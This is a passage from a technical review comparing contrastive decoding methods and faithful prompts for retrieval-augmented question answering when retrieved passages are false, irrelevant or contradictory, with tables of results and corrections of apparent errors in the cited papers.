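Even without CAD, the scores depend heavily on answer format. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.25% on correction cases with greedy decoding because it answers in full sentences. Mistral 7B, answering without any passage, scored 71.75% on facts that Jiang and colleagues had selected because it could recall them. The final scoring was stricter than their selection step, which accepted any answer containing the right name.

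CoCoA's released code blocks the stop token at the start of an answer. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) removed this block, and this change alone raised Ministral 3 8B's score with CoCoA from 22.2% to 63.2% on passages that restated the right answer.

### Tests with more right answers to lose

CAD has more room to lower scores in Tao and Agrawal's own test, because ordinary decoding scores well above zero there. They wrote passages that included a tempting wrong detail, such as the wrong year, but not the right answer. For a question about when the Articles of Confederation took effect, which was in March 1781, the passage mentions 1777 and 1780.

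With these passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.2% on exact match with ordinary decoding and 11.4% with CAD. Exact-match scoring doesn't fully explain the gap, because when GPT-4o mini graded the answers by meaning, on a larger sample, the scores were 51.3% and 32.5%. The other two models also scored lower with CAD on both measures.

The size of the effect is less certain. Llama scored higher with the misleading passages than with no passage (40.8%) when GPT-4o mini graded the answers, but lower under exact match. The errors also differ in kind, because some passages are false, while others give a true date for a different event, so a model that chooses that date has misread the passage.

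*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) separates wrong answers from refusals. Its documents are small sets of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, in which Pham and Tran replaced the fact that answers the question with a false one. In 267 cases, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer without the false facts.

| Method | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt and decoding | 19.9% |
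| CAD | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 69.7% |

All three methods gave the right answer in only 11% to 13% of these cases, but they differed in how often the model declined to answer. With ordinary decoding, it declined about two-thirds of the time. The contrastive methods mostly replaced refusals with false answers. A user would probably prefer the refusals, but the accuracy score would barely change.

The formula alone doesn't explain why AdaCAD did worse than CAD, since AdaCAD's *t* is usually lower. Pham and Tran ran existing methods from their official code where they could, and AdaCAD's prompt ends with "Answer:", which may discourage refusals. Part of the increase could therefore come from the prompt.

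They also checked whether AdaCAD's weight reflects which source is right. When the supplied facts were false, the weight averaged 0.375 if the model already knew the answer and 0.367 if it didn't, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The weight was somewhat higher for false facts than for true ones about the same question, so AdaCAD weighted the text slightly more heavily when it was wrong.

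The same amplification helped when the facts were true. In that case, AdaCAD scored 66.8 (right answers minus wrong ones), the highest of any method tested, compared with 55.7 for ordinary decoding. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents tested contained an error, AdaCAD scored about 10 points below ordinary decoding and CAD about 5 points below.

The four research groups that reported these newer results each proposed a competing method, such as Jiang and colleagues' Adaptive Regime Routing, so they had a reason to show CAD's weaknesses. But they used different models, documents and scores, and all found that CAD changes some right answers to wrong ones.

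### When does following the text stop paying?

The results for each value of *t* also show how many documents can be false before a system would do better to ignore them. Pham and Tran prove that the average score of any fixed method changes linearly with the share of true documents, if nothing else about the documents changes. The lines for two methods can therefore cross at most once.

Start with conflicts in which either the text or memory is right, and let *f* be the share in which the text is false. Moving from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1 gains correct answers in the correction cases and loses them in the resistance cases. The two balance when

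*f* ÷ (1 − *f*) = correction points gained ÷ resistance points lost

For Llama 3 8B, the gain is 59.5 − 2 = 57.5 points and the loss is 91.5 − 4.5 = 87 points. The ratio is 0.66, which gives an *f* of 40%. If more than 40% of the conflicts involve a false document, the model does better without the documents. The last column repeats the calculation for CAD at *a* = 1.

| Model | Points gained, greedy | Points lost, greedy | Break-even, greedy | Break-even, CAD |
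| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.50 | 87.00 | 40% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.25 | 66.50 | 58% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.50 | 73.25 | 55% | 26% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.50 | 92.50 | 48% | 41% |

On this test, CAD scored lower than greedy decoding on both kinds of case, so greedy decoding is better whatever the share of false documents.

Blending with *t* = 0.25 or *t* = 0.5 is never the best choice for any of the four models, whatever the share of false documents among the conflicts. With Llama 3, for example, *t* = 0.75 is best up to a share of 48%, and above that share it is best to ignore the text.

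Blends may do better with real search results. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, also varied *t* from 0 to 1 and found that accuracy rose and then began to fall before *t* reached 1. Many of their passages lacked the answer, and on some questions the text and the model's memory agreed.

Most systems encounter many of those agreement cases, which lower the break-even point because a true document adds nothing when memory is already right, while a false one can still do harm. Llama 2 13B is the best model for estimating this effect, because its scores on known facts are almost the same with and without a true passage. The table assumes that false documents are equally common for known and unknown facts, and that the model scores nothing when memory and text are both wrong.

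| Share of answers the model knows | Break-even share of false documents, greedy |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 79% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 90% | 9% |

A model that knows 90% of the answers would therefore do better without the documents if more than about one in eleven were false. If Llama 2 knew 80% of the answers, it would do worse using CAD at *a* = 1 than using no documents, even if every document were true. It would score 71.2% with CAD, 75.4% without documents and 92.3% with greedy decoding, although some of CAD's loss probably comes from answers of the wrong length.

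## Does prompting or decoding add more errors?

Contrastive decoding caused more misreadings (incorrect-match errors) than a good prompt did for each memory error (over-confidence error) it removed, according to the most detailed comparison so far. That comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues' paper introducing their own method, FaithfulRAG. The combined opinion-and-instruction prompt added about five misreadings for every ten memory errors it removed. Among the contrastive decoding methods, CAD added about ten and COIECD about fifteen. But some of the paper's figures contradict one another, and later comparisons don't always rank the methods in the same order.

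### How the study sorted errors

Zhang and colleagues used KRE's altered passages from SQuAD and MuSiQue. MuSiQue's questions are more complex and require combining several facts. They kept the longer passages, which are more like real search results. They used Llama 3.1 8B to compare an ordinary prompt with three faithful prompts (combined, attributed and role-play) and two decoding methods (CAD and COIECD).

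They sorted the errors in four steps:

1. Ask the model the question without a passage and record its answer.
2. Ask again with the altered passage.
3. If the second answer is wrong and identical to the first, count an over-confidence error.
4. If the second answer is wrong, differs from the first and appears in the passage, count an incorrect-match error.

All remaining errors, including refusals, go into a third group. Suppose a passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 and joined France and Britain. Without the passage, the model answers "Germany".

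| Answer with the passage | How the study counts it | Is it true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | Correct | No |
| Germany | Over-confidence error | Yes |
| France | Incorrect-match error | No |
| I don't know | Other error | Makes no claim |

A model that follows the false passage answers "Taiwan", which this test scores as correct. The incorrect-match errors, such as "France", are therefore misreadings of the passage. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in these errors partly to models adopting claims from the passage without checking them, but adopting the passage's main claim gives the right answer on this test.

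Answers that follow false text in a passage count as correct, so they raise the accuracy score and are left out of the error counts. On altered MuSiQue passages, CAD raised Llama's accuracy from 67.8% to 72.6%, which means Llama gave more of these false answers.

The sorting rule doesn't check whether the model's memory was right, so an over-confidence error can repeat a false memory.

### Errors removed and errors added

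The tables show the share of all answers in each group. In the SQuAD table, the rows for the combined and attributed prompts correct an apparent mix-up in the paper.

**Altered MuSiQue passages**

| Method | Over-confidence | Incorrect-match | Other | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 13.6% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Combined prompt | 8.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% | 29.6% |
| Attributed prompt | 9.8% | 4.9% | 22.4% | 37.1% |
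| Role-play prompt | 3.1% | 18.3% | 49.3% | 70.7% |
| CAD | 8.8% | 10.8% | 7.8% | 27.4% |
| COIECD | 5.7% | 17.7% | 10.7% | 34.1% |

**Altered SQuAD passages**

| Method | Over-confidence | Incorrect-match | Other | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 16.4% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 30.5% |
| Combined prompt | 10.0% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 26.6% |
| Attributed prompt | 12.2% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 30.2% |
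| Role-play prompt | 9.0% | 14.1% | 14.9% | 38.0% |
| CAD | 10.7% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 28.7% |
| COIECD | 7.2% | 20.2% | 7.6% | 35.0% |

Every method reduced over-confidence errors on both datasets, and nearly every one increased incorrect-match errors. The next table shows the changes averaged over the two datasets, and its last column gives the ratio of errors added to errors removed.

| Method | Over-confidence errors removed | Incorrect-match errors added | Added per error removed |
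| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined prompt | 6.0 points | 2.8 points | 0.5 |
| Attributed prompt | 4.0 points | 2.6 points | 0.6 |
| CAD | 5.3 points | 5.5 points | 1.0 |
| Role-play prompt | 9.0 points | 10.1 points | 1.1 |
| COIECD | 8.6 points | 12.8 points | 1.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the combined prompt and CAD, because they removed similar numbers of over-confidence errors. The prompt added about half as many misreadings as CAD. COIECD removed more memory errors than either, but it added more misreadings for each one it removed.

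The attributed prompt's effects differed greatly between the datasets, which its average doesn't show. On MuSiQue, it slightly reduced misreadings but added 9.1 points of other errors. On SQuAD, it removed some memory errors but added a greater number of misreadings.

Role-play is a prompting method, but it added about as many misreadings per memory error removed as CAD, a decoding method. Nearly half of its MuSiQue answers fell into the "other" group, which includes its many refusals. A refusal can't be a misreading, so the 18.3% misreading rate understates how often the model misread the text when it did answer. Excluding the "other" group, 36% of answers were misreadings, compared with 6% for the ordinary prompt.

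### Mistakes in the published figures

The paper's appendix appears to swap the SQuAD error counts of the combined and attributed prompts. As printed, the combined prompt's three groups add up to 30.2%, but its total is 26.6%, while the attributed prompt's groups add up to less than its total. Swapping the counts back makes both rows add up and reproduces the average changes that the paper's text gives for the combined prompt, which are 6.0 points fewer over-confidence errors and 2.8 points more incorrect-match errors.

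Another mistake in the main text makes prompting look worse. It says prompting methods reduced over-confidence errors on SQuAD to 9% and raised incorrect-match errors to 14.1%, but those figures are for the role-play prompt alone. The other two prompts average 11.1% for over-confidence errors and 11.3% for incorrect-match errors.

The paper's headline figures for faithful methods are a 6.65-point cut in over-confidence errors and a 6.42-point rise in incorrect-match errors. These numbers appear to be swapped, because the figures in the main text average to a cut of 6.42 and a rise of 6.65. Correcting the SQuAD slip as well brings both changes to 5.9 points. The methods therefore added an average of one incorrect-match error for each over-confidence error they removed, although that average combines prompts with decoders, which added more errors for each one they removed.

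There is a more serious contradiction in the results for COIECD. In the error table, it makes more errors than the ordinary prompt on both datasets, 34.1% and 35.0%. In the paper's main results, its accuracy is 70.5% and 71.8%, which implies error rates of 29.5% and 28.2%, lower than the ordinary prompt's. If the accuracy figures are right and all the surplus errors are in the incorrect-match group, COIECD's ratio falls from 1.5 to about 0.8, below CAD's, so the study's results don't show which decoder is worse.

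### Does suppressing memory weaken comprehension?

Zhang and colleagues argue that these methods forcibly suppress the model's memory, which damages its understanding of the passage. A simpler explanation is that these passages were already hard for the model. Once a method stops the model from using its memory, it has to give another answer, which may also be wrong.

Suppose a model gives 16 wrong answers from memory on 100 questions. A method then makes it answer six of those questions from the retrieved passages instead, and it reads three passages correctly and misreads three. Misreadings can rise by three in this way without any change in the model's comprehension. Total errors fall by three, and no right answers are lost.

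The combined prompt's results fit this explanation. On MuSiQue, it reduced over-confidence errors by 5.5 points but increased misreadings by 2.6 points and other errors by 0.4, so total errors fell by 2.5 points. On SQuAD, total errors fell by 3.9 points.

CAD also lowered total errors, by 4.7 points on MuSiQue and 1.8 on SQuAD. On MuSiQue, misreadings rose slightly more than memory errors fell, but other errors fell by 5.5 points, and some of those could have become misreadings. COIECD, by contrast, raised total errors by 2.0 and 4.5 points in the error table, so at least that many right answers must have become wrong, unless the higher accuracy figures are the correct ones.

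These totals can also hide damage. If a decoder corrects ten answers and spoils eight, the total shows only an improvement of two. Detecting this requires following individual answers, as Lee and colleagues did on six models. With unaltered passages, CAD turned 12.2% of the models' right answers into wrong ones. Randomness in the models' word choice explains only part of this, because asking again without CAD spoiled 2.7%.

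Before contrastive decoding selects the first word of an answer, the model has processed the passage exactly as it would under ordinary decoding. The contrast can then discard a correct answer that the model had already found, so poor comprehension isn't the best description of the damage.

Lee and colleagues' results support this account. Among right answers that appeared in the passage, CAD turned 15.1% wrong when the model's answer without the passage was also right, and 11.5% when it was wrong. A penalty on remembered answers would produce that difference, but a general loss of comprehension wouldn't obviously do so. Two related decoders showed the opposite pattern. They contrast the prompt with another prompt that also contains a passage, so they subtract memory less directly.

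Some of the new errors may not be misreadings. The sorting rule would count the shortened answers that Jiang and colleagues found, such as "Greenland" for "Greenland shark", as incorrect matches, even though the model had found the right part of the passage. On TriState-Bench's correction cases, CAD lowered Qwen2.5 7B's exact match by 64 points but its F1, which gives credit for partly matching words, by only 44. Part of the exact-match loss therefore came from answers that still shared words with the right one. Lee and colleagues found that when CAD changed an answer that appeared in an ordinary passage, 41% of the replacements did not appear in that passage. Zhang and colleagues' rule would class those replacements as "other", or as over-confidence errors if they repeated the model's memory.

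### What happens on unaltered passages?

If suppressing memory weakened comprehension in general, models should also misread unaltered passages. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the original versions of the same passages. CAD lowered Llama's accuracy from 84.0% to 81.9% on MuSiQue and from 95.2% to 91.1% on SQuAD. (The paper prints the MuSiQue loss as 3.1 points, but the scores differ by 2.1.) COIECD lowered the scores by only 0.7 and 0.1 points, and the combined prompt also barely changed them.

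COIECD's result does not fit the comprehension explanation well, since it made more incorrect-match errors than the other decoder on altered passages but did almost no harm on the originals. This may be partly because COIECD mostly leaves decoding unchanged when no other answer is close in probability. The test on original passages can also miss misreadings, because a model that misreads an unaltered passage can still answer correctly from memory.

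*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* reports similar results. With Llama 3 8B, COIECD lost 0.3 points on TriviaQA and 1.1 on SQuAD compared with ordinary decoding. With one of the models in that study, CAD lost 42.3 points on TriviaQA and 52.0 on SQuAD. COIECD looks like the safer decoder for accurate passages, regardless of how it ranks on altered ones.

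### Do the results hold for other models?

Zhang and colleagues sorted errors only for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, however, they give both the accuracy and the memorization ratio, which together allow a rough estimate:

original answers = substituted answers × ratio ÷ (1 − ratio)

With the combined prompt on MuSiQue, for example, 76.9% of Qwen's answers matched the substitute and the ratio was 15.3%. These figures imply that about 13.9% matched the original answer and about 9.2% matched neither. The table averages such estimates over the two models and two datasets.

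| Method | Original answers removed | Answers matching neither added | Added per answer removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined prompt | 2.0 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 |
| Attributed prompt | 3.9 points | 1.5 points | 0.4 |
| CAD | 5.6 points | 4.5 points | 0.8 |
| COIECD | 9.0 points | 10.4 points | 1.2 |

The order is the same as for Llama. These estimates are rougher, because answers that match neither name include refusals as well as misreadings, and the paper may use different matching rules for its two scores. Prompting also had a much smaller effect on these models, which explains part of its advantage.

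On MuSiQue, COIECD improved Qwen's memorization ratio from 17.3% to 9.8%, but accuracy fell from 75.2% to 69.7% because Qwen made more errors of other kinds, which the ratio does not count.

CAD looks less helpful than it did with Llama 3.1 when the results include the paper's three other models, which range from Llama 3.2 3B to a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On average across all six models and both datasets, the combined prompt lowered total errors by 1.4 points and the attributed prompt by 0.5, while CAD made no difference and COIECD raised errors by 0.7. CAD's effect on MuSiQue varied widely, from 10.2 points fewer errors with Llama 3.2 3B to 14.6 more with the DeepSeek model. The combined prompt's effect varied less, from 4.6 points fewer errors to 4.0 more.

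### Is the method or its strength to blame?

Lee and colleagues' comparison also included a prompt that strictly instructed the model to answer only from the passage, even if the passage contradicted what the model knew. They tested this prompt alone and combined with CAD.

| Method | Score change, altered | Score change, ordinary | Other answers switched to the passage's, altered | Right answers spoiled, ordinary |
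| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict prompt | +2.2 | 0.0 | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| COIECD | +7.7 | −1.9 | 21.6% | 11.9% |
| CAD | +7.8 | −2.1 | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| Strict prompt with CAD | +9.6 | −3.6 | 28.0% | 15.8% |

The strict prompt and AdaCAD performed almost identically, although one changes the input and the other changes decoding. CAD and COIECD had more than twice as much effect on altered passages, but they also turned about three times as many right answers wrong on ordinary passages. Adding the prompt to CAD increased both effects further. In this comparison, how strongly a method favors the passage seems to matter more than whether it works through prompting or decoding.

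Varying CAD's strength suggests the same. At *a* = 0.25, CAD gained 3.7 points on altered passages and 0.2 on ordinary ones, slightly better than the strict prompt on both. At *a* = 2, it gained 8.0 points on altered passages and lost 7.7 on ordinary ones. Doubling *a* from 1 to 2 improved faithfulness on altered passages by 0.2 points and reduced accuracy on ordinary ones by 5.6.

A prompt can still add fewer errors than CAD when the two improve faithfulness by similar amounts. On datasets that Lee and colleagues had not used to choose settings, the strict prompt gained 3.6 points on altered passages and CAD gained 3.5. The prompt lost nothing on ordinary passages, while CAD lost 1.8 points. In the FaithfulRAG study, the combined prompt and CAD also removed similar numbers of memory errors, but CAD caused more misreadings.

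Word-matching may exaggerate CAD's losses. Lee and colleagues also had two language models grade the answers, accepting paraphrases. Averaged over altered and ordinary passages, CAD scored 1.5 points below ordinary sampling with one grader and 1.1 points above it with the other. The strict prompt scored slightly above ordinary sampling with both graders, by 0.5 and 1.2 points.

### Comparisons that disagree

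*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), a later paper that shares authors with FaithfulRAG, reran some of the same methods. It reports exact-match scores on SQuAD and on ConFiQA, a set of questions whose passages contradict known facts. The ConFiQA figures below are for its simplest questions, which need only one fact.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, ConFiQA | Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | Qwen3 8B, ConFiQA | Qwen3 8B, SQuAD |
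| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 49.0% | 46.0% | 64.2% | 44.9% |
| Combined prompt | 67.4% | 47.7% | 69.2% | 46.1% |
| Role-play prompt | 74.7% | 43.7% | 67.3% | 29.7% |
| CAD | 38.1% | 41.8% | 62.0% | 44.5% |
| COIECD | 60.1% | 50.3% | 73.6% | 55.2% |

CAD scored below the ordinary prompt in all four columns and COIECD scored above it. This reverses the pattern in the FaithfulRAG paper's error table. COIECD also beat the combined prompt in three of the four columns. These scores don't separate misreadings from answers that repeat memory, so they can't confirm or refute the ratios for Llama, but they suggest that COIECD's poor result there doesn't generalize.

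The two papers also report very different scores for the same prompt on the same model. On FaithEval's science questions, Llama 3.1 8B with the combined prompt scored 68.1% in the FaithfulRAG paper and 15.1% in the later one. The later figure is an exact-match score, which may account for some of the gap, but the ordinary prompt's score differed much less between the papers, at 63.3% and 53.1%. Differences of a few points in either paper therefore warrant caution.

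*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with COIECD on a wider range of models. It tried 12 prompts per dataset and chose among them for each model. It tested both methods on eight of its models, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen2.5 32B. The average share of answers that followed the text across those eight was as follows.

| Passages | Ordinary | Chosen prompt | COIECD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
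| Natural Questions, unaltered | 64.6% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| Natural Questions, name swapped | 55.3% | 57.3% | 54.9% |
| CounterFact, one false sentence | 47.8% | 97.4% | 43.5% |

On Natural Questions, neither prompting nor the decoding method COIECD had much effect. Nearly all of prompting's gain came from one small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the other seven models averaged almost no change. On CounterFact, where a typical passage might say that Barack Obama was born in France, the chosen prompts roughly doubled how often models repeated the falsehood, while COIECD slightly reduced it.

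The CounterFact result probably reflects the baseline more than the effect of prompting. As Hagström and colleagues point out, their ordinary CounterFact prompt contained no instructions or worked examples, while the one for Natural Questions had both. A better prompt therefore had a lot to fix on CounterFact but little on Natural Questions. Hagström and colleagues also chose settings by average performance across all types of passage, including irrelevant ones for which answering from memory counted as correct. That would have discouraged settings that follow the text most strongly, so COIECD's small effect here doesn't show how many errors it would add at full strength.

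## What happens when the retrieved text is irrelevant or contradicts itself?

A single false document contains one wrong answer that conflicts with the model's memory. An irrelevant document contains no answer, and documents that disagree contain several, so telling a model to follow the text doesn't determine how it should answer in either case.

When the retrieved text is irrelevant, the right response depends on what the user wants. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the passage says that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and the question asks whether he founded Microsoft. They expect "I don't know" and count "yes" as an error, because the passage doesn't mention Microsoft. Kim and colleagues score answers against the truth, so they would count "yes" as right. Someone asking about a contract needs to know if it doesn't cover the point, while someone searching the web would usually prefer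 a fact from the model's training to no answer.

When documents disagree, the model has to choose between them or report the disagreement. What it learned in training can help it choose if the fact is public, but not if the documents are a company's internal emails.

### Adding "I don't know" to the options

Zhou and colleagues tested abstention on RealTime QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about recent news that come with documents from web searches. They added "I don't know" to the options and made it the correct answer wherever the documents weren't enough to answer the question. The test had 63 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question was about which African country the runner Mo Farah was trafficked from to the UK, and the search had returned a short biography of a gas campaigner. GPT-3.5 chose "Somalia" with the base template and "I don't know" with the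 combined opinion-and-instruction template.

| Model | Worked examples | Template | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | None | Base | 100% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | Combined | 100% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Three | Base | 100% | 73.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Three | Combined | 100% | 89.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | Base | 88.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | Combined | 88.7% | 36.7% |
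| Llama 2 7B | Three | Base | 56.5% | 69.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Three | Combined | 43.5% | 91.8% |

The percentages are consistent with 49 unanswerable questions, so without examples the combined template raised GPT-3.5's correct abstentions from 15 to 43. It did not reduce the number of answerable questions the model got right.

The same wording had made GPT-3.5 accept more false names. Both results make sense if the wording turns a question about the world into a question about the passage. A remembered answer is then no longer relevant, whether the passage contradicts it or doesn't address it.

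With three worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 got about eleven more unanswerable questions right under the combined template but about eight fewer answerable ones, so its overall accuracy rose only from 62.2% to 64.9%. Adding the examples had already cut its accuracy on answerable questions from 88.7% to 56.5%, a larger drop than the wording caused. Llama 2 seems to have learned to say "I don't know" more often without getting much better at telling when to say it. Zhou and colleagues suspected something similar in the smaller models related to GPT-3.5, where the opinion wording didn't improve the models' estimates of whether the documents held an answer.

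### Prompts and decoders on the same questions

FaithfulRAG (Zhang et al.) compares prompts with contrastive decoders on RealTime QA. The paper describes the test set as six questions from one week, but this must be a mistake, because the scores fit the original 113 questions. The table reports accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions combined.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Combined prompt | Attributed prompt | CAD | COIECD |
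| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 75.2% | 76.9% | 61.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.7% | 81.4% | 83.0% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.2% | 51.3% | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.5% | 84.9% | 77.9% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.7% | 60.2% | 61.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek 16B | 51.3% | 60.2% | 53.1% | 49.6% | 51.3% |

With Llama 3.1 8B, both prompts helped and both decoders hurt. Mistral gained 3.6 points from CAD and 6.2 from COIECD but nothing from either prompt. Another prompt, which used role-play, did help Mistral, raising it to 76.9%, far above both decoders. The role-play prompt lowered Llama 3.1 to 48.6%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to refusals.

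These differences amount to only a few questions. With CAD, Llama 3.1 got six fewer questions right and Mistral got four more, and with 113 questions each score has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The averages over the six models are steadier. On average, the combined prompt raised scores by 4.6 points and the attributed prompt by 3.1, while CAD lowered them by 4.1 and COIECD by 3.4.

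CAD may wrongly steer a model away from "I don't know". It penalises whatever answer the model favours without the document, and for a question about recent news that may well be "I don't know". Suppose an irrelevant page lowers the probability of "I don't know" from 0.60 to 0.50 and raises "Somalia" from 0.20 to 0.30. At *a* = 1, "I don't know" scores 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.42 and "Somalia" scores 0.30 × 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 0.45, so CAD answers "Somalia" when "I don't know" was correct. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of question, so we can't tell from them how often this happened.

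### Why doesn't CAD ignore irrelevant text?

CAD changes nothing when the model's probabilities are the same with and without the document. Shi and colleagues point out in a footnote that this happens when the document is independent of the answer, so in theory CAD should ignore irrelevant text.

The mathematics is right, but the condition depends on the model's probabilities, not on whether a person would call the document irrelevant. In an example with made-up probabilities, someone asks for the capital of Australia and the search returns an accurate page about the Sydney Opera House.

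| Token | From memory | With the page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| everything else | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The page has no information about capitals, but "Sydney" appears in it many times. Greedy decoding still outputs "Canberra". CAD at *a* = 1 gives Canberra a score of 0.43 and Sydney 0.64, so it outputs "Sydney".

Adding a passage can shift the model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the subject. Kim and colleagues note that a chat model may open with "According to the given context" when it has a passage and answer directly when it doesn't. The two runs then differ at the first word because of phrasing, and contrastive decoding amplifies that difference too.

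Tao and Agrawal use "neutral regression" for cases where a model loses a correct answer even though the text gave no good reason to change it. In one example, the question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model's own knowledge and the passage both supported Michael Gambon, and ordinary decoding gave that answer. The contrastive decoding methods CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all answered "Richard Harris", the actor who had died. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 also lost correct answers without contrastive decoding, when Tao and Agrawal only added a passage to the prompt, especially one with a tempting wrong detail.

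Retrieval often returns irrelevant text alongside useful text. In HotpotQA, each question comes with two paragraphs that together support the answer and up to eight that don't. Lee and colleagues report average F1 scores across six models of 63.5 with ordinary sampling, 63.1 with a strict prompt, 60.8 with CAD and 58.3 with both. Distractors can't explain all of CAD's loss, because it lost slightly more on unaltered Natural Questions passages, which had no added distractors. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026), a study of questions about images, links the harm more directly to the search step. Contrasting a single retrieved text at a fixed strength beat most earlier decoders when the search results were good, but performed significantly worse as the results deteriorated.

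### Adaptive Contrastive Decoding

Kim and colleagues designed Adaptive Contrastive Decoding (ACD) for irrelevant passages. It starts from the prediction without the passage and adds a fraction *t* of the shift that the passage causes:

*t* = entropy without the passage ÷ (entropy without the passage + entropy with it)

Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on one token and high when it spreads probability across many. If adding a passage changes entropy from high to low, *t* approaches 1 and the passage dominates; if entropy goes from low to high, *t* approaches 0 and the model's memory dominates. Because *t* never exceeds 1, ACD interpolates between the two predictions, whereas CAD amplifies the passage's influence.

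In the Canberra example, the page raises the entropy from 0.75 to 0.85, so *t* is 0.47. The odds are then 2 to 1 for Canberra, compared with 1.4 to 1 under greedy decoding.

Kim and colleagues gave four base models the top search result for each question. They call a result gold if it supports the right answer and noisy otherwise. The table shows exact-match scores for Llama 2 7B.

| Questions | Passage | Greedy | CAD | ACD |
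| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Gold | 87.4% | 73.7% | 88.0% |
| TriviaQA | Noisy | 33.5% | 24.8% | 42.1% |
| Natural Questions | Gold | 61.3% | 51.6% | 56.6% |
| Natural Questions | Noisy | 12.4% | 9.1% | 17.9% |
| PopQA | Gold | 81.2% | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| PopQA | Noisy | 7.8% | 6.0% | 11.5% |

The overall scores imply that noisy passages made up about half of the top results for TriviaQA and about 60% for the other two datasets. They nearly cancelled the benefit of retrieval on TriviaQA, where Llama 2 7B scored 60.2% with passages and greedy decoding, and 59.0% without passages. ACD raised the score with passages to 64.9%.

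CAD scored below greedy decoding for every model and dataset, with both noisy and gold passages. Noise made the losses worse. On TriviaQA, for example, CAD lost about a quarter of Llama 2 7B's correct answers with noisy passages and about a sixth with gold ones.

ACD's caution lowers its scores when the passage is good. On gold Natural Questions passages, it scored 1.1 to 4.7 points below greedy decoding with all four models, although its gains on noisy passages more than made up for this.

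The researchers also tested whether the weight tracks the quality of the passage. They compared questions the model could answer without a passage, given a noisy passage, with questions it couldn't, given a gold passage. For a random pair with one question from each group, the weight on the first token ranked the two correctly 73% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the groups also differ in whether the model could answer without the passage, and the formula includes the model's uncertainty without it, so a weight that reflected only whether the model could answer without the passage could also have scored well.

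### Evidence-guided Contrastive Decoding

*ECD* (Sui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps ACD's formula but replaces entropy with another measure of uncertainty. The paper argues that probabilities show only which token the model prefers, not how much evidence it has. For example, the logits 10, 8 and 5 give the same probabilities as 82, 80 and 77.

Their method, Evidence-guided Contrastive Decoding (ECD), treats larger logits as more evidence. It takes the 25 highest, sets any negative ones to zero, and multiplies two quantities:

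- the expected entropy, which is high when the evidence is spread over many tokens
- the number of tokens ÷ the sum of (logit + 1) over those tokens, which is high when there is little evidence in total

With just the three tokens above, the second quantity is 3 ÷ 26 = 0.115 for the low logits and 3 ÷ 242 = 0.012 for the high ones. ECD would therefore treat the prediction with high logits as much more certain.

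This isn't obviously justified. The standard training objective depends on a model's probabilities, which don't change when the same number is added to every logit, so it doesn't directly make the overall logit level track evidence. The level may do so anyway, and the results give some support to the idea.

To simulate a poor search, Sui and colleagues used the tenth-ranked passage instead of the first and excluded passages that contradicted the model's memory. The table shows exact-match scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

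| Questions | No passage | Greedy, noisy | CAD, noisy | ACD, noisy | ECD, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 61.6% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 56.4% | 62.3% |
| Natural Questions | 36.5% | 22.4% | 24.5% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
| HotpotQA | 35.9% | 25.5% | 32.3% | 37.7% | 40.8% |

On TriviaQA, an irrelevant passage lowered the model's score by 24 points under greedy decoding, and ECD recovered all 24. With gold passages, ECD scored within about a point of greedy decoding on all three datasets.

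The other two rows are harder to interpret. ECD beat the model's unaided score by 8.7 points on Natural Questions, which is odd if the passages held nothing useful. Some tenth-ranked passages may have contained the answer, or having any passage may have changed how the model worded its answers. Either would also help explain why CAD beat greedy decoding there.

Neither ACD nor ECD protects much against false text. On NQ-Swap, where the expected answer is the false name in the passage, both gave that name about as often as ordinary decoding with the passage. A well-written false passage can make a model confident, and both methods then give the passage a high weight.

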